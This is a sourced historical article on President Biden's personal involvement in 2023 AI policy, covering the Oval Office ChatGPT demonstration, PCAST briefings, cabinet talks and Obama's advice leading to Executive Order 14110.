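# President Biden's personal engagement with generative AI risk in 2023

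## Background: the White House and generative AI at the start of 2023

Joe Biden, president of the United States from 2021 to 2025, was personally involved in his government's response in 2023 to generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. That year he watched a demonstration of the chatbot ChatGPT in the Oval Office, questioned scientists and company chiefs about the technology, met researchers and advocates in San Francisco, and saw fake pictures of himself. On October 30 he signed Executive Order 14110, about 20,000 words of instructions on AI. It is harder to establish how much his own interest shaped the order than these events suggest, because many of the best stories about that interest come from aides who worked on the order.

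The White House already had an AI policy at the start of 2023, but it was mostly a civil rights policy. It focused on software that might reject a loan application or misjudge a patient, and much less on software that generates text and images or imitates voices.

### ChatGPT and language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. The program responds to typed questions and instructions in ordinary prose. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) calls it the fastest-growing technology product in history and traces it to seven years of work at OpenAI on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text.

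A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. In training, developers run an enormous quantity of writing through the model. At each point, the model computes how likely every possible next piece is, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. To answer a question, the trained model starts from the user's words, adds a likely next piece, and predicts again from the longer text until the answer is complete. It produces legal briefs and song lyrics by the same process. Nothing in that process checks sentences against the facts, so false sentences can be as fluent as true ones. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told Steven Levy in a 2024 interview for *Wired* that people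 train these systems on data and then use them to make "startlingly good statistical predictions".

### Who could put a subject before the president

The White House chief of staff is mainly responsible for rationing the president's time and "decides who gets to see the president", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern*. *Chief of Staff* (2024), a guide for incoming administrations by scholars at the White House Transition Project, covers "guarding the door to the Oval Office" and controlling the flow of paper. Much of the paper goes through the staff secretary. According to the project's companion guide, *Staff Secretary* (2024), this person decides which memos go to the president, judges whether a given staff member's view is pertinent, and makes sure that somebody answers the questions the president asks after reading.

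The White House changed its chief of staff as ChatGPT was spreading. Axios' *Biden confirms Jeff Zients will be chief of staff* (2023) reported on January 27 that Zients would succeed Ron Klain, who planned to leave after the State of the Union address in February. Introducing Zients to the staff a few days later, Biden (2023) described his work repairing the government's health insurance website, at the budget office and the National Economic Council, and on the COVID response, but did not mention AI (*Remarks on the Resignation of Ronald A. Klain*). By June, Zients's office was drawing up federal actions on AI, and top officials were meeting about it two or three times a week, according to the White House account in Boak's *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (2023).

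In December 2020, Biden chose Bruce Reed as a deputy chief of staff, a position under the chief of staff, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Makes More Senior Hires, Including Deputy Chief of Staff*. Reed already knew Biden well. He had run Biden's vice-presidential office from 2011 to 2013 and travelled with him through the 2020 campaign, according to the transition team's press release of December 22, 2020. He had also worked on technology policy. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and media, and he helped negotiate California's 2018 consumer privacy law. The nonprofit's founder, Jim Steyer, was on the guest list when Biden met AI experts in San Francisco.

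Reed returned to the nonprofit Common Sense Media in 2025. Its announcement, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), credits him with leading the effort that produced both the AI companies' safety promises and Executive Order 14110. Common Sense Media had an interest in praising its new hire, but the claim has some outside support. In December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Zients and Reed had both taken "a special interest in AI policy" and had worked to get companies to sign public pledges.

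Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a Senate-confirmed post, and was also assistant to the president for science and technology, which made her Biden's chief adviser on both subjects. She sat in the Cabinet, as the White House had announced in *President Biden to Nominate Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022). She had trained as an applied physicist, led two federal research agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Pentagon's DARPA, and spent 15 years in Silicon Valley as an executive and investor. She started at OSTP in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out.

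Congress created OSTP in 1976 to supply the president with "scientific and technological analysis and judgment", according to the founding act, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). OSTP advises and coordinates but cannot regulate companies. In 2023 it also housed the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created too.

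In her third role, Prabhakar co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of experts from outside the government. The White House's page *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* lists 28 members, all unpaid, from universities, industry and nonprofits. The other co-chairs were Frances Arnold, a bioengineer at Caltech, and Maria Zuber, a planetary geophysicist at MIT. The American Institute of Physics noted when Biden filled the council's seats in 2021 that members need no Senate confirmation and that the council is in principle responsible directly to the president.

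Formally, Reed reported to Zients, who reported to Biden. Prabhakar advised Biden directly and could bring PCAST's scientists with her, though anyone who wanted time on the president's schedule would normally have had to go through the chief of staff's office. AI seems to have got onto that schedule easily, because the officials who controlled it were, according to Axios, among those in the White House who cared most about the subject.

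### The policy already in place

The administration's main statement on AI was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which OSTP announced in a blog post on October 4, 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Prabhakar had only just taken over OSTP from Alondra Nelson, who had led it while the Senate considered Prabhakar's nomination, so the Blueprint was more the work of Nelson's OSTP than of Prabhakar's.

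OSTP set out five principles. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective automated systems, from discrimination by algorithms, and from abusive uses of their data. They should know when an automated system is in use and how it reached a result that affects them. They should also be able, where appropriate, to opt out and deal with a human being. The Blueprint was, as National Law Review described it, a "non-binding set of guidelines". On the day it appeared, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) called existing US regulation of the technology "minimal or nonexistent".

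OSTP's examples of harm included patient-care systems that proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities, and social media companies that collected personal data without limit. The Blueprint covered automated systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. That could include a chatbot if, say, a clinic used one to turn patients away. The principle on safety also calls for testing before release and for the option of not releasing a system, which would suit a powerful language model as well as a hiring tool. But in its statement of the principles, OSTP did not mention chatbots, deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings and videos that show real people saying or doing things they did not), or loss of control (the risk that AI systems come to act against human wishes and cannot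 be stopped).

On February 16, 2023, Biden signed the *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), which includes a few lines on AI. ChatGPT had been public for eleven weeks, but the order does not mention it. Most of the order is about equity across the whole government, with long passages on rural development, federal contracts and equity teams inside each agency. Biden named AI among the new technologies from whose design and use the government should "root out bias", and told agencies to build, buy and use it "in a manner that advances equity". He also told them to consider ways of giving their civil rights offices a say in decisions about AI and of protecting the public from algorithmic discrimination, which the order defines in almost the same words as the Blueprint. These duties applied only to federal agencies, not to OpenAI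 or any other company.

In early 2023, NIST, the standards agency that Prabhakar had once led, released an AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. When Biden listed his administration's earlier steps in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he put the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the February order together in a paragraph on equity and civil rights. This grouping is a fair indication that the White House understood them as equity and civil rights measures.

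The emphasis had changed by the autumn. *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (Prabhakar, 2023), given to a House subcommittee on September 14, lists four categories of AI risk. The first is fake content and fraud. The second is safety and security, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of new biological threats. The third is privacy and civil rights, and the fourth is jobs and the economy. The concern that had made up nearly all of the policy in February was now one category of four. This is evidence of a change within the administration, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from Biden.

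### Timeline, March to October 2023

- March: Prabhakar demonstrates ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office, by the date in Levy's article.
- March 30: Prabhakar sets out the administration's approach to AI at the Summit for Democracy, as Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*.
- April 4: Biden meets PCAST to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI.
- May: Technology company chiefs come to the White House, where Biden speaks to them of "enormous potential and enormous danger".
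- June 20: Biden meets researchers and advocates at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco.
- July 21: The White House announces voluntary commitments, a set of safety promises, from seven AI companies.
- September 12: Eight more companies make the commitments.
- September 14: Prabhakar tells Congress that the administration is developing an executive order on AI.
- October 26: Biden reviews the order with his aides in the Oval Office.
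- October 30: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.

### The kinds of evidence

Transcripts and pool reports are the firmest evidence of Biden's part, since people made them at the time and for the record. A pool report is a timed note by the journalist who follows the president for the whole press corps. An official transcript can be just as exact. The transcript of Biden's remarks about Zients shows that he began at 5:27 p.m. in the East Room and that the press office released the text the next day. These records show what Biden said in public, where, and on what day, but they don't cover what happened after reporters left the room, which is most of what matters here. On April 4, Biden made short public remarks and then talked with PCAST in private. News stories from the following days, such as *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023), can establish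 the date and his public words but contain much less about the private conversation.

Accounts of Biden's private discussions of AI come mainly from his aides, some of whom talked to reporters while the work was going on. In August 2023 Prabhakar told the Associated Press that she had spoken with Biden about AI "several times" and found him "laser-focused" on understanding it. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) carried the interview, edited for length and clarity. Reed told the agency, for its story on the signing of the executive order, that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Both aides spoke while their memories were fresh, but they were promoting a policy they had helped to make and had good reason to describe the president as curious and decisive. Reed's remark appears in both Fortune (2023) and PBS's *Biden signs executive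 order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, but these are not independent sources, because both ran the same Associated Press story.

Other accounts appeared more than a year after the ChatGPT demonstration. Levy's interview with Prabhakar, which describes it most fully, was published in May 2024, and TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) followed that September. Levy dates the demonstration to March 2023, while TIME puts it six months before the October order, which would mean the end of April. The difference may only be rounding, since Levy also writes that the order came "six months later", and March to October 30 is nearer seven. If the demonstration took place in March, Biden had already seen ChatGPT when he met with PCAST on April 4. If it took place in late April, the PCAST meeting came first, and the demonstration looks less like the start of his interest. Both articles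 rely on Prabhakar's memory, so comparing them cannot settle the date. However, she also recalls that Biden had just attended a public ceremony, and the date of that ceremony could help date the demonstration.

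## The ChatGPT demonstration in the Oval Office

The ceremony Prabhakar recalled was the presentation of the National Medal of Arts on March 21, 2023, where Bruce Springsteen, the rock singer from New Jersey, was to receive a medal. Biden's *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts* (2023) include a joke to Springsteen about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Biden's own state, Delaware. Biden told him it was "now a matter of law" that Delaware owned the Delaware River "to the high-water mark in New Jersey", and added, "So, for all I know, I can claim you as part of Delaware." Within a few weeks, Biden watched in the Oval Office as ChatGPT turned the same lawsuit into a song.

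### The prompts

Prabhakar's two interviews of 2024, with Levy for *Wired* and with TIME, supply most of the detail. The lawsuit came first. Quartz, summarizing what she told Levy, reported that Biden asked about it because he had just given Springsteen the medal. He and Prabhakar then told the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, a child of about six. "Immediately these words start coming out", she recalled, and the words were "OK, kiddo, let me tell you, if you had a fight with someone". (Biden uses "kiddo" too. He had said it to the novelist Ann Patchett at the medal ceremony.)

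Next they asked for a legal brief, the written argument a lawyer submits to a court, and got what Prabhakar called a "very formal legal analysis". Then they asked for a song about the case. *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time. Here's how that went* (Varanasi, 2024) adds that they wanted it in Springsteen's style.

In the Oval Office, Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's Resolute desk. Varanasi lists the picture among ChatGPT's tasks, but Quartz describes a separate demonstration of a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Quartz's version is more likely because ChatGPT produced only text at the time.

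According to Prabhakar, Biden's first reaction was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She told Levy that he already knew about the technology, but the demonstrations "gave him direct experience" of it. His next reaction matters more for policy. In *Arati Prabhakar*, she recalls that he "immediately went to" how people were going to use it, what other countries were doing, and what the implications and risks were. She was paraphrasing him some 17 months later, and most politicians would want to be remembered for asking these questions, but they are obvious enough that there is little reason to doubt he asked them.

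Jeremy Diamond's CNN report *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, published in June 2023, much closer to the event, supports part of this account. Diamond wrote that an aide typed prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the Supreme Court's ruling and turn it into a Springsteen song while Biden and several advisers watched. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar were in the room. The meeting also covered what AI would mean for cybersecurity and jobs, which fits Prabhakar's memory that the conversation turned quickly to uses and risks. By the end, Diamond wrote, Biden had reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority.

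Diamond did not name his source for the scene. He quoted interviews with Zients and Prabhakar, who had both been present, so the story may well have come from one of them or their staffs. The White House included the article in a roundup of press coverage the next day, *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023). Diamond's account is therefore a poor independent check on the White House, but a good check on Prabhakar's memory. The lawsuit, the song and the president's amazement were all in print nearly a year before her interview with Levy, so she did not invent them in hindsight. Prabhakar is the only source for the first grader, the legal brief and the dog.

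Diamond's detail about the typing also helps clarify some looser descriptions from that spring. On May 4, 2023, when technology company chiefs visited the White House, an unnamed official told Reuters that Biden had "experimented with" ChatGPT. Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) reported the same and added that the tool fascinated him. At that afternoon's press briefing, a reporter asked what Biden had asked the chatbot, but the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not say. According to Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 5/04/23 Transcript* (2023), she confirmed that he had had extensive briefings on ChatGPT and "knows how it works", and said that she hadn't asked him for his thoughts on it. If the officials had the Oval Office session in mind, Biden's experiment consisted of suggesting things for somebody else to type. He may also have tried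 the program on his own, but neither Prabhakar nor Diamond describes that.

### The date

The demonstration cannot have taken place before the medal ceremony, which began at 4:50 p.m. on March 21. It had almost certainly happened by May 4, when White House officials were saying that Biden had tried ChatGPT (Boak, 2023, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*). Within that window of about six weeks, Levy's date of March is the earliest, followed by Diamond's early April and the late April that TIME's wording implies. Varanasi's "last spring" is consistent with all three.

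Early April is the best supported of these dates. Diamond wrote less than three months after the meeting, while the other dates come from articles published more than a year after it. He also places the medal ceremony "weeks earlier", which fits early April better than March, because April 4 was two weeks after the ceremony and a March demonstration would have followed it within ten days. Late April seems unlikely, and TIME's "six months" before the order was probably rounded. The last days of March remain possible, since someone describing a March 30 meeting to a reporter in June could easily say "early April".

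An early April date puts the demonstration within days of Biden's April 4 meeting with PCAST. It would have made sense for his staff to show him a chatbot shortly before he questioned the panel of scientists about AI, but that is a guess, and the demonstration could equally have come just after the meeting. Either way, it did not start the White House's interest in AI. Diamond wrote that the priority of AI had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks before Biden reminded his aides of it. This weakens the more dramatic accounts, in which seeing ChatGPT write a song led Biden to make AI policy.

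### The lawsuit

Biden's joke had several real cases behind it, because New Jersey and Delaware have been fighting over the Delaware River for more than a century. In 1905 they settled a dispute over fishing rights with a compact, a formal agreement between states, but left the boundary unresolved, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains in *New Jersey v. Delaware (134 Orig.) and Order List*. A disagreement over an oyster bed then brought them back to court.

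The U.S. Supreme Court settled the boundary between New Jersey and Delaware in *New Jersey v. Delaware* (1934). Most of the trouble concerns a circle with a twelve-mile radius around the Delaware town of New Castle. Inside the circle, Delaware owns the whole river, up to the low-water mark on the New Jersey side. South of it, the boundary follows the main shipping channel, so each state owns part of the river. The Court traced Delaware's unusual claim to an old deed that included the river in the territory it conveyed. In a decree the following year, the Court fixed the circle's centre at New Castle's former courthouse.

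The U.S. Supreme Court's 2008 case, again *New Jersey v. Delaware*, arose from the oil company BP's plan to build a liquefied natural gas plant on the New Jersey bank with a 2,000-foot pier, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules for Delaware in state water boundary dispute* (2008). Delaware's territory begins at the low-water mark, so the pier would have extended into Delaware, which refused permission. New Jersey sued in 2005. During the dispute, Delaware considered mobilizing its National Guard, and a New Jersey legislator proposed putting the battleship New Jersey, by then a museum, back into service, according to Wiggin and Dana.

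The legal argument centered on two articles of the 1905 compact. Article VII let each state continue to exercise "riparian jurisdiction of every kind and nature" on its own side of the river, riparian meaning connected with the bank. New Jersey read this as giving it sole authority over any wharf attached to its shore, even the part beyond the boundary. Delaware cited Article VIII, which left each state's territory and jurisdiction unchanged except where the compact expressly said otherwise. A special master appointed by the Court to examine the dispute concluded that New Jersey's authority was not exclusive, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case. The justices sided with Delaware, 5–3, on March 31, 2008, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, according to Ballotpedia's *State of New Jersey v. State of Delaware*. The two states have "overlapping authority" over "extraordinary"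 projects of this kind, so New Jersey's approval was not enough.

Biden was therefore right that Delaware owns the river up to the New Jersey shore, at least near New Castle, but he had the wrong water mark. The Court set the line at low water in 1934 and repeated it in 2008. The difference is the strip of shore that the tide covers and uncovers, which on Biden's version would belong to Delaware and on the Court's belongs to New Jersey. (Springsteen was safe either way. His home town of Freehold is well inland.)

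### What the demonstration could teach

The mistake doesn't spoil the joke, but it shows how little the people in the Oval Office could have learned about whether ChatGPT's answers were true.

Checking a summary of a court case takes somebody who knows the case. Biden probably knew it better than anyone else in the room, but he had recently told an audience in the East Room that the boundary was at high water. The same mistake from ChatGPT would have sounded right to him, and the correct answer, low water, might have looked like an error. The prompt was also ambiguous, at least as Diamond gives it, because the 1934 case about the boundary and the 2008 case about the pier have the same name. A summary that confused the two could have read as smoothly as a correct one. Prabhakar quotes only the opening of the first-grade version, so outsiders can't check the answers.

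Mistakes in most of the tasks, such as the song about a river boundary, were also unlikely to hurt anyone. But the legal brief could have cited a precedent that doesn't exist or misstated what the Court held, and its formal style would have made such mistakes harder to notice.

The session apparently showed the range of what ChatGPT could write. From one set of facts, it produced a children's explanation, a lawyer's argument and a set of lyrics, without being reprogrammed. A language model predicts each next word from the text so far, including the instruction, so a request for a brief makes different words likely than a request for a first-grade explanation does. Watching this happen in a few seconds, on a subject one was joking about two weeks earlier, is more convincing than reading about it in a memo.

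The case was a slightly easier test than it looked, because Supreme Court opinions are public documents that several free legal websites reprint. A model trained on vast amounts of online text had very likely processed them, even though the case is obscure to most people and Prabhakar called it "relatively obscure".

ChatGPT's range of uses was important for a president to understand because governments had mostly been thinking about AI one use at a time, and it is hard to write a rule for each use of a program that will attempt nearly anything a user types. When the European Union drafted its AI law in 2021, Boak reported, it concentrated on risky applications such as live facial scanning and barely mentioned chatbots. By May 2023, its negotiators were scrambling to add rules for general-purpose systems.

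The Oval Office demonstration would not have revealed bias, because bias is a pattern across many answers. To find out whether a chatbot treats one group worse than another, a tester has to send it the same request many times, changing only a name or another detail, and compare the results. Even then, the cause may be unclear. Boak noted that OpenAI and other companies had been secretive about their training data, which made it harder to tell why a chatbot gave biased or false answers. Axios reported that even the creators of these systems couldn't say exactly why they produced a particular output.

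Biden saw a few prompts about a river, a song and a picture of his dog. Dangerous abilities are hard to see in a friendly demonstration like this. To find them, testers have to try to get the program to help with a cyberattack, for instance, and keep rephrasing the request after it refuses. In May 2023 several AI companies agreed to let hackers test their systems in public that August at DEF CON, a conference in Las Vegas. Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that this would let skilled people do the work in "one kind of big burst", though probably less thoroughly than a prolonged audit.

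## Briefings from scientists, the cabinet and private advisers

PCAST met with Biden on April 4, 2023, probably within days of the ChatGPT demonstration. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), citing a White House official, places the demonstration in an "April lesson in AI", which agrees with Diamond's early April date. Later in the year Biden discussed AI with his cabinet, Barack Obama, PCAST again and Reid Hoffman, a Silicon Valley investor. Reporters saw only the opening minutes of the official meetings and nothing of the private ones, so most of what is known about their content comes from attendees who liked what they saw.

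### April 4 at the White House

In his *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), Biden called the PCAST session one of his favorite meetings and recalled that as vice president he used to keep the members late because he wanted to learn more. He described AI as an opportunity to address disease and climate change and a risk to society, the economy and national security. He spent longer on social media, which he thought had already shown what powerful technology can do to young people without safeguards, and he asked Congress for a privacy law. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be.

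The rest of the meeting was private. Biden thanked the three co-chairs by name but none of the council's other 25 members, so it isn't clear who else was there. The White House had said he would discuss protecting rights and safety, according to the Associated Press story published by PBS as *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe* (2023). The AI Bill of Rights, which Biden also cited in his remarks, used the same language. Ambrose, who covered the meeting for the American Institute of Physics the following week, reported the public remarks but not what the scientists told Biden.

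The meeting is still good evidence that Biden treated AI as a priority. He devoted a session with his science council to it four months after ChatGPT's release, when his administration's AI policy was mostly about civil rights.

### The working group on generative AI

About five weeks later, PCAST launched a working group on generative AI. Its leaders were Laura Greene, chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. Four of the other seven members worked for companies with a stake in the technology: Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, Bill Dally at Nvidia, Lisa Su at AMD and Phil Venables at Google.

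*PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023), a White House announcement, covers good uses of AI, such as designing drugs and proteins, and dangers such as impersonation, bias and loss of privacy. But the working group's five questions to the public were all about deception, and none dealt with weapons or loss of control. The group asked how anyone can be certain that a recording comes from its claimed source, and what to do about people who use AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs. It also asked how to detect disinformation, how to teach people to recognize fakes, and how to keep "AI-generated noise" from drowning out the messages that real people send to their elected representatives.

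Executive Order 14110 later called for watermarking, which means placing a detectable mark in AI-made content so that its origin can be checked. The public's answers to the working group's questions probably came too late to be the source of this idea, since the group accepted submissions until August 1 and AI companies had already included watermarking in their voluntary commitments on July 21. But members of the group could have pressed the idea on the White House before then.

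The group held its first public session on May 19, during a PCAST meeting in San Diego. The outside speakers included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the economist Daron Acemoglu. PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), do not list Biden among the participants. Prabhakar missed the meeting because she was in Japan for the G7. Li met Biden in San Francisco a month later.

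### September 27 in San Francisco

PCAST's other meeting with Biden is much better documented, largely because of *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023). Michael Collins of *USA Today* was the pool reporter that day, and the White House gave him a list of 14 participants, half the council.

Prabhakar and Zuber represented the co-chairs. Five of the working group's nine members came: Greene, Tao, Horvitz, the Stanford economist Jon Levin, and Saul Perlmutter, a Berkeley physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 2011. The others were

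- Inez Fung, an atmospheric scientist at Berkeley
- Andrea Goldsmith, dean of engineering at Princeton
- Paula Hammond, a chemical engineer at MIT
- Dan Arvizu, a former director of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory
- John Banovetz, chief technology officer of 3M
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation
- Joe Kiani, head of the medical technology company Masimo.

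Biden sat at the head of a U-shaped table at the Fairmont hotel. The press entered at 12:06 p.m., he started speaking at 12:13, and the press left at 12:22. His motorcade left for a fundraiser at 2:49, so the private session could have lasted more than two hours, but Collins did not report when it ended.

In his *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), Biden named two priorities, AI and access to good health care, and talked at some length about COVID vaccines and rural hospitals. He said he had a "keen interest" in AI and would take executive action on it that fall. The order was therefore already planned when the scientists began their private briefing, and Prabhakar had told Congress two weeks earlier that it was coming.

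Biden also told the council about his earlier meetings with 10 or 12 of what he called AI's "major initiators", and the "vast differences" among them over its potential and its dangers. By September he had evidently heard enough from experts to notice that they disagreed. The evidence is a transcript rather than an aide's memory, and it is more convincing because he made the remark in passing during a rambling speech.

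Fung told a local television station on her way out that she "came out totally floating on air" (KTVU, *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit*). She thought the president understood AI as the major scientific transformation of the moment, and said he had held meetings on its potential as well as its risks. He had also asked the council about wildfires and shown concern about firefighters' equipment and training. Biden had appointed Fung to the council, and she was plainly delighted. But she was not on his staff and she spoke the same day, so hers is one of the better accounts of a private briefing.

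### The origins of the universe and the 100-year flood

The Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that a Nobel Prize-winning physicist told Biden how AI might explain the beginning of the universe. Another scientist showed him how AI could simulate extreme weather, including 100-year floods.

The agency did not name either scientist or date the talks. September 27 is the more likely date, because KTVU reported that the council's topics that day included extreme weather, and Biden said before the press left that the council had just heard how AI could transform research. Perlmutter and Fung both attended and have relevant specialties, but no account identifies them as the speakers. Other members also knew extreme weather well. Five days before the April meeting, PCAST had taken up a report on extreme weather risk led by Levin and the Princeton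 ecologist Steve Pacala, according to FABBS's *PCAST Advances Hazards Resilience and Public Health Workforce Reports* (2023).

The flood example suits a president because the problem is easy to explain and expensive to get wrong. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Engineers have traditionally estimated the size of such floods from past measurements, but a century of records contains only about one example. If the climate has changed since the records began, the older measurements also reflect odds that no longer apply.

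One alternative is to simulate the present climate for thousands of years and count the floods. In 10,000 simulated years there should be about 100 floods of the 1-percent kind, enough to estimate how bad they are. But conventional models solve physical equations for the atmosphere step by step, which takes enormous amounts of computing at fine detail.

At PCAST's May session, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia described an AI model that made forecasts about 45,000 times faster than current weather models. Such a model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and then predicts the next state directly. With the extra speed, forecasters can simulate many possible futures instead of a few, and so get a better idea of the rare disasters.

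A model trained on past weather reflects the same outdated climate as the flood records. To keep their model stable over much longer periods than an ordinary forecast, Anandkumar's team had to build in scientific knowledge, including constraints from the Earth's spherical shape. That helps, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in conditions warmer than any in the data. Boak and O'Brien do not say which method the scientist showed Biden, or whether anyone raised this problem.

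Cosmologists test a theory of how the universe developed by simulating it from an assumed starting point and comparing the result with the galaxies that telescopes find. AI can speed up the simulations, so researchers can try more starting points and theories. This is some way from explaining the origins of the universe, although Tao said in 2024 that AI-assisted modelling might one day generate new fundamental theories in physics.

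Both subjects came up in Biden's speech when he signed the executive order. In *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he said that AI was helping the National Weather Service predict weather events and helping the Webb space telescope, whose pictures had made him think of science fiction when he saw them on his phone. Weather and the cosmos are an unusual enough pair that the choice was probably not a coincidence. But his speechwriters could have found these examples without a Nobel laureate, and he also mentioned commuters looking for the shortest way home.

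Biden was worried about AI, but he already believed in its benefits before the scientists briefed him. On April 4, before the council spoke to him in private, he named disease and climate change as problems AI could help with. The briefings probably gave him specific examples to support that general belief.

PCAST's discussion with Biden may also have influenced the executive order, which told the council to write a report on AI's potential in research on major social and global problems. When the council took up the report on April 23, 2024, Prabhakar said that PCAST had met with Biden in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research. The White House had acted on AI through the year, she said, and the order had then asked for the report, according to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). She did not say that the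 meeting led to the request, but both concerned AI in research. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* dates the discussion to September.

The working group began by asking the public about disinformation, but its final report was about science. Tao explained that the order had assigned AI's wider effects, such as those on national security, education and jobs, to other bodies. He presented eight fields that AI was changing, including drug discovery, weather and climate modelling, and cosmology. The group also urged Congress to fully fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The administration already had this idea before either of the council's meetings with Biden. Ambrose reported that Prabhakar had promoted it in a speech on March 30, 2023.

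### The cabinet

Boak and O'Brien report that Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings. Biden's remarks to reporters at the October 2 meeting confirm this. He said he wanted an update on "the promise and peril of artificial intelligence, which we talked about last meeting". The *Remarks Prior to a Cabinet Meeting* (2023) do not date the earlier discussion or describe it. The October agenda also included gun violence, and Biden opened by discussing how Congress had narrowly avoided a government shutdown.

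Landers and Barr report that at a cabinet meeting, almost certainly the one on October 2, Biden urged the departments to work together on policy recommendations for AI, and that Commerce and Homeland Security took the lead on those about national security. The signing was four weeks away, and Biden described the session as an "implementation update", so he was probably not asking his secretaries whether the government should act.

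The cabinet secretaries' cooperation mattered because they run the agencies that an executive order instructs. An administration official told reporters that the agencies would have between 90 and 365 days to complete their tasks, with the safety and security tasks due first. A president who raises the subject in person makes it harder for a department to neglect those deadlines.

The accounts differ on how quickly Biden wanted to act. Zients remembered him insisting that the government move at least as fast as the technology. A White House official told Landers and Barr that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed because the policy was so important. He may well have said both in different months, but both are also things a White House would want people to believe about a president.

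### Barack Obama

In early November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, NBC News reported that he had asked Obama to help with it. Both men's offices confirmed Obama's involvement to the Washington Examiner (*Barack Obama has been working for months*, 2023). The two spoke by phone in June and had lunch later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Some of these took place by video, according to *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, The Daily Beast's summary of the NBC report. Aides said it was the first time Biden had asked Obama to help shape a major policy.

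The Examiner also reports that Obama discussed AI with Biden after noticing the breakthroughs of 2022, and that Biden urged him to consult with the administration. If that conversation happened in 2022, it would be the earliest sign of Biden's interest, well before anybody showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. But the wording leaves the date unclear, and the White House official cited by Landers and Barr mentioned only the lunch in June. This is too little evidence to date Biden's interest several months earlier.

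Landers and Barr write that Obama "helped draft" the policy, which probably overstates his role, since they and the Examiner describe only conversations. Obama met with AI company leaders and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. He also consulted academics and advocates, and discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Neither article attributes a sentence or provision of the order to him.

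The most definite claim came from a senior official in Obama's office, who told the Examiner that Obama had played a key role in the voluntary commitments, the agreement with companies to encourage testing of new AI models before release. The timing is consistent with this, since the White House announced the commitments about a month after the lunch, and a call from Obama could well have helped persuade a reluctant executive. But the idea of testing was older. Biden had said on April 4 that companies must make sure their products are safe before making them public, and several companies had agreed in May to the public hacking exercise in Las Vegas.

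In his statement on the order, reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order*, Obama recalled commissioning a study of AI seven years earlier, as president, and praised Biden's administration for its "sense of urgency", but said nothing about advising it. In *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*, an interview recorded within hours of the signing, he told The Verge that he had been talking to the administration about AI, though this does not show what he advised.

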